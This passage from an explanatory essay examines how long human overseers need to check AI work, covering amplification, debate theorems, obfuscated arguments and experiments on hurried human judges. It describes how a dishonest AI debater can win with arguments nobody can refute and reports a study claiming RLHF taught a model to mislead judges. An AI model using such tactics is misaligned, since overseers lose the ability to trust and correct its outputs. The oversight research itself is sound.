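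His sentence about pivotal outputs contains no time limit, but it is about what people can check in the time available. Near the beginning of the essay, he says he is discussing what people are on course to solve "in practice in time on the first critical try", not anything "being impossible in principle". He thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, ordinary science could overcome every difficulty on the list. People could therefore acquire the knowledge they lack, but it would take them years. He says that someone from the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not understand why cold air comes out, because they would not know the physics. They could learn it, but not before they had to decide whether to switch the air conditioner on.

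Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He adds that his hopes for alignment do not depend mainly on this point.

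Christiano gives no number of hours either. His evidence comes from working researchers, who check one another's results to a deadline, so he is presumably thinking of limited time. But those deadlines come from a world in which people also did the research. In the same post, he expects it to take years rather than decades, with a real chance of only months, to go from AI having a large impact to an unrecognisably transformed world. Suppose AI systems did 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work in that time and checking took one percent as long. Checking would then take 100 researcher-years, which a few hundred qualified people could do in six months but twenty could not.

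Christiano could be right that checking is far easier than doing, and Yudkowsky could still be right that people will not manage to check what matters in time. They disagree about how much more AI systems would know than people, and Christiano thinks the systems may understand much the same things as people do, only somewhat better. But neither gives a number that would settle whether people would have enough time to check.

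### Amplification

Christiano had earlier proposed *amplification*, a method for questions that are too large for one person to answer or check, such as whether a program ever reveals a password. It splits the question into parts that people can deal with quickly.

1. A person reads the question and splits it into smaller ones, such as which modules handle passwords and whether each of them encrypts what it stores.
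2. Copies of the person answer the smaller questions. A copy who finds a question too large splits it again, which produces a tree of questions. The questions at the bottom, called leaves, are small enough to answer directly.
3. Each person combines the answers from below and passes the result up, until the first person can answer the original question.
4. Developers train a model to imitate the whole tree, so that it gives the tree's answer straight away.
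5. In the next round, the trained model takes the place of the copies. A person who consults ten copies of a model that already imitates a tree is in effect at the top of a larger tree.

People cannot really be copied, so in practice the copies are other workers or models that imitate a person.

The idealised version is HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH's answer to a question is the answer a person would give if they could ask HCH any further questions. The definition is recursive, so expanding it gives a tree with unlimited levels. Wentworth calls it "the infinite bureaucracy" and thinks it would repeat the ordinary failures of delegation at every level. One of his readers objects that HCH is an abstract definition for thought experiments, not a plan for an organisation.

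As defined, HCH limits each person to a short time but does not limit the total time. If it answers a question correctly, then people could answer that question in principle, even though no individual worked for more than, say, ten minutes. This does not mean that anyone understands the answer, since the person at the top has read ten short reports and taken them on trust.

### A million leaves

Even a modest tree of questions takes decades of working time to answer. If each question splits into ten, over six levels, the tree has a million leaves. At ten minutes per leaf, answering them takes 10 million minutes, or about 167,000 hours. The tree also has 111,111 questions above the leaves. If splitting each one takes five minutes and combining its answers takes another five, they add about 18,500 hours. Answering the original question therefore takes roughly 185,000 hours, or 93 working years.

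The calendar time could be short. If a million qualified people were available at once, the splitting would take 30 minutes, the leaves ten and the combining another 30, for a total of 70 minutes, but no company has that many qualified people waiting.

Training is supposed to save people this work. When a person produces a training example, the current model answers the subquestions, so the person only splits one question and combines ten answers. Leike reports that OpenAI needed about 50,000 human comparisons to train InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback. If amplification needed 50,000 examples for each of the tree's seven layers, counting the leaves, and each example took ten minutes, the examples would take about 58,000 hours to produce. That is less than a third of the time needed to run the tree once, and the finished model could then answer any number of questions.

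In exchange, developers have to assume that the model gives the answer the tree would have given, even on questions for which nobody has run the tree. They can test one layer at a time by comparing the model's answer with that of a person who consults the previous model. But small errors can accumulate across layers. Suppose each answer has an independent one percent chance of introducing an error, and any wrong answer makes the one above it wrong. A tree with one level of splitting contains 11 answers and gives the right final answer 90 percent of the time. With two levels it contains 111 answers and is right 33 percent of the time, and with six levels it is almost never right.

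The people who combine the answers can prevent this if they recognise bad ones, perhaps by putting the same question to two copies and comparing the results. So whether checking is easy still matters in amplification, at every point in the tree. Comparing copies of the same model helps little if they make the same mistake. Leike prefers a related method, *recursive reward modelling*, in which people rate a model's work with help from AI assistants instead of producing answers for it to imitate. He points out that his method depends on evaluation being easier than generation, and that imitation gains nothing from this difference.

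### Ten minutes each

Amplification also requires people to do their small share of the work well without seeing the rest. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this with human workers and called it *factored cognition*. In one set of experiments, programmers took turns at a coding problem, each working for ten minutes before handing over to someone who knew only what the earlier workers had written down. A worker who spent four minutes reading the notes and two updating them would have four left for the problem.

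Ought reported another experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, but each saw only one step, without the review or the other steps. Together they detected some of the arguments for false claims because a step looked implausible. But they disagreed so much about which steps were valid that Ought described the method as brittle, even for arguments of only a few steps. Ought expected larger argument trees, more kinds of evidence and better instructions to help. The result is still discouraging, because film reviews are easy to read and participants struggled to judge single steps, which is supposed to be the easy part.

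According to Bowkis and colleagues, the main proposals for scalable oversight still assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each part of a split task. In alignment research, they expect experts to keep disagreeing about some parts, such as how much people can learn about one model from an experiment on another. They think splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often it is.

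Combining the parts can be even harder. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a five percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss it is at least about five percent. Ten reviewers could check one study each, find nothing wrong and never learn about the shared assumption. The fourteen engineers had the same problem with the ten-million-line program.

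### Google DeepMind's ideal overseer

Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight *amplified oversight*. Shah and colleagues define its goal using an imaginary overseer who fully understands the AI's reasons and, unlike real reviewers, has unlimited time to reflect.

A method does not necessarily achieve this goal just because each question a person must answer is small. Shah and colleagues say that amplified oversight reduces hard questions to ones that they "hypothesize can be supervised", and they warn that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. They also think it plausible that AI will speed up its own development until very little calendar time is left to notice problems. The definition doesn't specify how good the feedback must be when the overseer has only an hour.

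The main example is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether they contain a real flaw. At ten pages an hour, a lawyer would need 300 hours to read a 3,000-page contract, but might need only five minutes to check a few lines.

The second AI saves the lawyer time when it points out a real flaw. If it reports nothing, the contract may be sound, or the AI may have missed a flaw, kept quiet about it or been unable to say where it lies. The ideal overseer would know which of these had happened, but a real lawyer would have to trust the second AI or spend the 300 hours checking the contract.

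## What do the theorems about debate promise a judge with little time?

In debate, developers train two AIs against each other and reward the one that convinces the judge. An AI that knows of a flaw in the other's work gains by pointing it out, so if it reports no flaw, that is meant to be evidence that the work is sound.

Since 2018, theorists have proved several theorems about what a judge can learn from a debate. These theorems consider the judge's effort, the debaters' computation, and the length of the transcript, meaning everything the debaters write. Each theorem limits some of these quantities and leaves others unlimited, and none gives a limit in minutes.

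### A trillion numbers in forty rounds

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the game, in which the debaters take turns making short statements and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument the debaters chose to pursue, not a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali.

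Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical question about each setting, but they show how much would follow if the debaters always played perfectly. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 40 additions and one test that a laptop completes instantly.

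The general theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H. In a debate with two statements, Alice wins on question q if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1. Longer debates alternate "there is some" and "for every" in the same way. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE.

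The theorem limits the judge's work and the number of statements to a polynomial, but it doesn't limit the debaters' computation. This hardly matters for counting the primes below a trillion, which an ordinary computer can do. A debate about the number of primes below 10²⁰⁰ would take the judge about 665 rounds, or 11 hours at a minute each. But the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any debater could carry out.

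Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". They also expected human time to run short, and proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts so that people would need to judge only some of the debates.

### Questioning copies of a debater

When people tried out the game, dishonest debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a remedy, *cross-examination*. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no information about the debate after that point, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit.

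Cross-examination also extends the theorem from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Alice can claim to have a solution of 10³⁰ characters without writing it down. Bob asks separate copies of her about particular passages, and the judge checks a few places where the passages should fit together. Because the copies can't communicate, they can reliably agree only by describing the same solution. The judge's work stays polynomial, but Alice has to have worked out a solution too long for anyone to store.

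In its trials with human debaters, the same team aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time in at most ten minutes. The theorem does not imply that judges would meet this target.

### When neither debater can find the mistake

A debater with unlimited computing power can always find the lie in an opponent's argument. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano showed how a dishonest debater can exploit an opponent with limited computing power.

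Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Nobody has publicly found the two primes, but fast tests show that the number is not prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here has 309 digits. The dishonest debater splits the numbers up to the square root into two halves and claims that neither contains such a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but does not know which, because finding out would mean factoring the number.

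This is the halving game from the prime-counting example, except that the honest debater now has to guess. After about 1,024 guesses, the chance that the debaters have reached the factor is around one in 10³⁰⁸. The judge tests the number they reached, finds that it is not a factor, and awards the debate to the liar.

An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument of this kind that both debaters know contains an error, though neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy while finding factors is hard. They were more worried by physics questions, because they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they were studying. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if the answer is wrong, argues that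 it supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has been allowed to assume so many falsehoods that the wrong answer is easy to support.

Judges could reject every long argument in which nobody can find a faulty step, but honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 steps when it was less than half complete. If an argument has 60 steps that must all be right, and a judge is 99 percent sure of each one independently, she should be only about 55 percent sure of the conclusion.

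Limiting the debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems that a judge can trust debate to settle from PSPACE or NEXP to MA. MA is roughly the class of problems whose answers have polynomial-length proofs that a fast checker can verify using some random choices. So most of the apparent power of the earlier theorems came from the debaters' unlimited computation.

Barnes and Christiano also observe that experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer, but can much less often write down, "in a reasonable length of time", an argument for it in which a layperson could verify every step. For example, a doctor may recognise a rash at a glance but be unable to write out such an argument. A judge with little time can't use an argument that exists in principle if no one can produce it before the judge has to decide.

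### One human judgement per debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, gave up unlimited debaters and got a much better result for the judge. In its simplest form, their protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer. Wherever the method calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
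2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human query.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by working through them all himself. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, while the number of human queries does not depend on T.

Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Someone has to decide whether each study contains a clear methodological flaw. If there are 400 studies and each decision takes 20 minutes, a person would need about 133 hours. In a debate, Alice gives her decision and reasons for all 400 studies, Bob disputes one, and the person spends 20 minutes checking that one.

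The protocol depends on Bob being good enough to find the false step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the task to checking a law drafted by Robert Moses, the New York official who gained enormous power by putting a few key phrases in bills that the legislature passed without understanding. A debate over such a bill would need an opponent as skilled in law as Moses.

The theorem does not limit T, the number of human-sized steps Alice must write out. As explained in the section on unlimited time, there could be far too many.

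People also disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a second theorem for human answers that are partly random. Alice predicts the probability that a person would say yes at each step, and if Bob disputes a prediction, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with the prediction. A quantity K measures how sensitive the final answer is to these probabilities. If everyone's probability of saying yes shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of questions put to people is proportional to K² and again does not depend on T.

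But a constant number can still be enormous. With K = 1, the protocol as printed requires the judge to collect 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question, or nearly 20 million. At a minute each, they would take 166 working years. The constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, and the version of the theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different ones. Still, the printed protocol has to detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's prediction, and by ordinary statistics a poll that accurate takes about 350,000 answers when opinion is evenly divided. One run also needs to be right only 60 percent of the time, so to reach 95 percent the judge would have to take the majority verdict of about 65 runs.

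The simpler protocol, which uses one query, is therefore the one that would save a busy judge time. It applies when people reliably agree about each step.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

One way to shorten the transcript is *recursion*, in which Alice expands only the steps that Bob disputes. Suppose her reasoning has 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. Writing everything out would take a million steps, but if Alice writes the first 1,000 and expands only the one Bob picks, the total is 2,000. However, recursion brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob may know that one of the first 1,000 steps is false without knowing which.

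*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives Bob an easier task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of pointing to a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge. Alice scores points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she scores more when the error is larger.

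Suppose Alice has 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can estimate that each has a 99 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains very little. If she hides the mistake in the same way at the next level, his error falls to about one in 10,000. In the older game, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false and lost 99 times in 100.

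The new rules make an honest Alice's task harder, since Bob can also express doubts about her true subclaims. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning that claim would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so the argument is 4-stable. If the conclusion instead requires all of 100 subclaims to be true, a one percent chance of error in each could add up to a 100 percent chance that the conclusion is wrong, so ρ is 100.

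The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and have since joined as authors. The definition given here is from the July 2026 version.

Alice needs stability to win with a true argument, but Bob does not need it to beat a false one. The protocol therefore errs on the side of safety by rejecting correct arguments that are not stable enough. Replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes pointed out that this excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that requires every step to be correct. She admired the technical work but did not think it solved the examples in her original post about obfuscated arguments.

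The judge answers only one question in each debate, but Bob may have to do a lot of computation. The theorem's limit on it includes a factor of 2³^q^, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts at a time. The theorem doesn't cover how many debates people would have to judge before the AIs learned to play well. Its guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over a range of questions, so she might still get away with lying about a rare one.

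### Reading 43 bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

Their central bound limits how much the judge must read when a circuit can compute the answer. A circuit is a network of simple units called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. For example, an AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

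Alice writes down the output of every gate. Suppose her final answer is wrong. The circuit's inputs are correct, so there is a first gate for which she wrote the wrong value. Her value therefore doesn't follow from that gate's inputs, which are both correct. Bob names this gate. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the value Alice gave the gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if Alice's value doesn't follow from the inputs. If Alice has been honest throughout, Bob has no such gate to name.

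For a circuit of a trillion gates, log₂ s is about 40, so the judge reads about 43 bits, which a person could do in a minute. Alice's transcript is a trillion bits long, and someone who read one bit a second would need almost 32,000 years to read it all. The definition doesn't limit the transcript's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra help that depends only on the question's length. The debaters must again be all-powerful to reach all of these problems. The paper leaves open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited power.

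According to the paper's conclusion, a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach any of a million places, which is impossible when reading fewer than about 20 bits. The paper's upper limit depends on the size of the circuit that would do the judge's work in an ordinary debate. With n² gates, the limit is 43 bits, and with n³ gates it is 63, which is still very little to read.

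A judge may need a long time to check even a few bits. In the theorem, each gate follows a fixed rule, so checking one takes no thought. In the caffeine example, however, a single bit might record that a study has no serious flaw. The judge can read this bit in a second but may need an hour with the study to decide whether it is right. The theorem also assumes that the judge already knows how all trillion gates fit together. Real arguments have no agreed wiring diagram, and someone would have to understand enough of the argument to draw one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions that need human judgement among their open problems.

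### The 256-hour debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most useful result for estimating a judge's hours, a simpler protocol for stable arguments. When Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too delicately on them. Otherwise the debate moves to a subclaim that he picks at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument, so he never has to know which subclaim is false.

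The measure of delicacy is *fractional block sensitivity*, also written ρ because it is equivalent to stability. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

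Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers, a majority, support some claim. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 meets the condition, and the total is 66/17, or about 4. This makes sense because if Alice is lying about the majority, at least 17 of her 66 papers do not support the claim, so Bob has about a one in four chance of choosing one of them.

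Now suppose the argument has five levels. Whether each paper supports the claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, and so on down to questions that a person can answer in five minutes each. Answering all of them would take about 9.5 billion (99⁵) judgements and nearly 400,000 working years.

In the protocol, Bob follows one path from top to bottom, and a person judges the small question at the end. If Alice's original answer is false, Bob has at least a one in four chance of staying on a false claim at each of the five levels, so he catches her with probability at least 1/4⁵ = 1/1,024. One run therefore guarantees little, but the runs are independent, so the chance that Alice survives N of them is at most (1 − 1/1,024)ᴺ. This bound falls to five percent at about 3,070 runs. At five minutes a judgement, those runs would take about 256 hours, or one eight-hour day for 32 people.

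The time depends heavily on the size of Alice's majorities. The table uses the same five levels, five-minute judgements and 95 percent chance of catching a false answer.

| Subclaims that Alice says are true, out of 99 | Sensitivity | Runs | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.2 | about 150 | 13 |
| 66 | 4 | about 3,070 | 256 |
| 55 | 9.2 | about 195,000 | about 16,000 |
| 50 | 50 | about 940 million | 78 million |

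With 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake is enough to remove the majority, and Bob has only one chance in 50 of finding it by choosing at random. When the evidence is this close, an honest Alice can't prove her case in the time the judge has.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels and the small questions are all different, then reaching the right verdict with probability 1 − δ (delta) takes at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ queries. For a 95 percent chance in this example, that is about 922 queries, or 77 hours. A better black-box protocol could therefore save at most about 70 percent of the 256 hours.

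This lower limit counts Bob's queries together with the judge's. In the theory, Bob can also consult human judgement by predicting what people would say, as a trained AI might. He could run the 3,070 trials on his own predictions and bring a person only a question on which he expects Alice to lose. This would take the person five minutes instead of 256 hours. Doubly-efficient debate always needs just one human query here, but Alice must write out, and Bob must examine, all 9.5 billion small questions and their answers. At 200 words each, the transcript for this one claim would be nearly two trillion words long. Li and colleagues consider that much work for the debaters infeasible in most cases.

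In either case, the person saves time by relying on Bob's search. If Bob reports no mistake, the person does not know from her own work that Alice is right. Someone who has watched 3,070 random trials end in Alice's favour has evidence that does not depend on Bob's ability to find mistakes.

### Judges who make mistakes

The 256 hours also depend on the judges being almost perfect. Suppose each judgement has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Over 3,070 runs, an honest Alice would have a 95 percent chance of losing at least once, so a rule that condemns her after a single loss would nearly always do so. To keep that chance below five percent, the judges could make no more than about one mistake in 60,000 judgements.

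A better rule is to have several colleagues check every claim that a judge rejects. Only a handful of the 3,070 claims would need rechecking, which adds a few hours at most. This works if the colleagues make different mistakes, but not if Alice has found a question that people systematically get wrong. Training an AI to win debates rewards it for finding such questions.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes such mistakes in the theory of a related setting, where a person questions a single AI. It states its guarantees in terms of two error rates that the method's user must supply: how often a check lets a false claim pass, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Anyone setting a time budget needs the same two rates, because both are likely to rise when people hurry.

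Li and colleagues also assume that people can easily check that each of Alice's splits is valid, for example that the claim follows if a majority of the 99 papers support it. They do not count the time this takes. The 3,070 runs would pass through about 8,400 different splits, and if a person spent five minutes on each, checking them would take another 700 hours. A fixed rule for splitting claims would avoid most of this work, but only for questions where the same rule applies at every level.

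### Arguments in which every step matters

Many safety claims join their subclaims with AND, so all of the subclaims must be true, not just a majority. For example, a program keeps its passwords secret only if *every* module handles them properly, and 98 good modules out of 99 are not enough.

For an AND of 99 true subclaims, reversing any one overturns the conclusion, so each subclaim must have a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 99. Over five levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie is as low as one in 99⁵, or one in 9.5 billion. He would need over 28 billion random runs for a 95 percent chance of finding a single fault, about three times as many judgements as checking everything once. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that rules out any other black-box shortcut.

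Even one AND in a mostly robust argument greatly increases the number of runs needed. If one of the five levels requires all 99 subclaims and the other four rest on majorities of 66, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1 in 99 × 4⁴, or about 1 in 25,000. A 95 percent chance of catching it then takes around 76,000 runs. At five minutes each, that is more than three working years, compared with 256 hours when all five levels rest on majorities.

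*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes a different approach but runs into the same obstacle. The researchers doubt that developers can count on having two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful, so they have a single AI convince the judge through a series of exchanges. If the AI's conclusion would survive changes to a fraction ε of the human answers behind it, the judge needs a number of human queries roughly proportional to 1/ε. The method therefore works well when ε is a tenth and badly when it is a billionth. Chen and colleagues explain that no method of this kind can handle every case, because if the result depends on each of many unpredictable answers, the judge has to check them all.

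They suggest making arguments more robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving similarly show that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the basic claims, though they leave open whether a judge can tell that the evidence is independent. Redundancy protects against a reviewer's occasional mistakes. It does not help much with the password, because three reviewers for each module still leave 99 modules that all have to be sound. A judge who has time to look at only one module needs a debater that can already identify the faulty one.

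## How well do people judge AI work when time is short?

Most of the theorems about debate assume the judge has a small error rate or none at all. In experiments with short time limits, human judges get from a sixth to more than half of their verdicts wrong. The older experiments used AI models that are long out of date, but their evidence about human judges is still relevant.

### Half an hour with a search engine

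Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so that people could not easily find the answers on the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent after spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would have scored 25 percent.

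Half an hour therefore raised the outsiders' score by about nine points. But they were answering the questions themselves, and someone checking an AI's worked solution might do better, or might believe a wrong one. The experts' score is also a reason for caution, because even without the questions they flagged in retrospect, they reached only 74 percent. This means a specialist disagreed with the official answer on about a quarter of the remaining questions.

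Many AI developers now test models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Rein and colleagues chose these questions partly because outsiders missed them, so Diamond exaggerates the usual gap between outsiders and experts.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judged a model's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge them.

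Wen and colleagues compared people's verdicts on a model's work before and after RLHF, using 250 questions for each of two tasks. In one task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was right. They could see the story and the model's argument for its choice. Most of the stories, which come from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, are about 5,000 words long and take around 20 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it.

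| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story, with a reward model built for this task | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Story, with a general reward model | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Program | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Random guessing would have been wrong half the time. The judges made an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540). But the trained model's programs were harder to follow, so the students judging them relied on a few simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27 percent of the full set.

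Part of this result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories off early during training. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right without learning to be right. In one of the three set-ups, they gave both models the full story and also switched to a newer base model. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the signs that the model was gaming its reward disappeared.

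Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't change the error rates before RLHF, when the judges already accepted more than 40 percent of the wrong answers about stories and 30 percent of the wrong programs. Those rates come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, which may be harder than average. Wen and colleagues also gave everyone the same amount of time on each task, so their study can't show how many of these mistakes the judges would have avoided with more time.

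### What is an extra minute worth?

QuALITY labels a question hard if most of a group of readers got it wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story. Readers with no time limit got 89 percent of the hard questions right. The size of the gap is partly an artefact, because the researchers chose questions that the hurried readers got wrong, but the 89 percent score shows that the questions are well within people's ability.

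In a pilot for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave about 55 online workers 60, 90 or 120 seconds per question. Accuracy barely changed with the time limit and was, if anything, slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate.

Time still matters, even though accuracy seems to be flat between one and two minutes. Two minutes is a tenth of the time it takes to read one of these stories, so workers under all three limits were probably searching for key words. Accuracy must rise somewhere between two minutes and a full reading, but none of these experiments shows where. Anyone who sets a time limit needs to know, because cutting a review from 20 minutes to ten could lower accuracy a great deal, even if cutting it from two minutes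 to one doesn't.

### Debates about short stories

The same team's main experiment tested whether arguments help a hurried judge. It gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story. One group saw only the story. A second also saw short quotations a writer had picked to support each answer, and a third saw all of this plus a brief written argument for each side. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half of the total, the three groups were right 68, 73 and 72 percent of the time. The quotations helped, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further.

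Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side replied to the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals by hired professional writers. It also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 candidates, and gave them five minutes for each judgement, when in a pilot they had typically needed about two minutes with the story. Judges were right 75 percent of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, and 72 percent when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it gives no sign of a large one.

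A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that debate did help. It also used QuALITY stories, but its judges could not read the story at all and saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted from it. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters after each round and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced their score.

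The judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates. Michael and colleagues also ran 96 sessions of *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who is told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 74 percent of those sessions, and advisers defending a wrong answer fooled them 40 percent of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancy.

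The ten-point difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the consultancy sessions began several months after the debates. Michael and colleagues measured the length of sessions in rounds and words, so their result can't be converted into minutes. They also found that in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

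When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right 78 percent of the time after AI debates and 80 percent after AI consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and worse than people at defending a wrong answer. Current models are far better at both, so this result is weak evidence about how debate would work today.

### When the judge is a model

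Human judges are slow and expensive, and much of the later research replaces them with AI models. A model can read a long transcript in seconds and doesn't get tired. These experiments can show whether a kind of debate gives a weaker judge useful information, but they don't directly measure how many hours a person would need.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training a lone adviser to be persuasive brought no such improvement.

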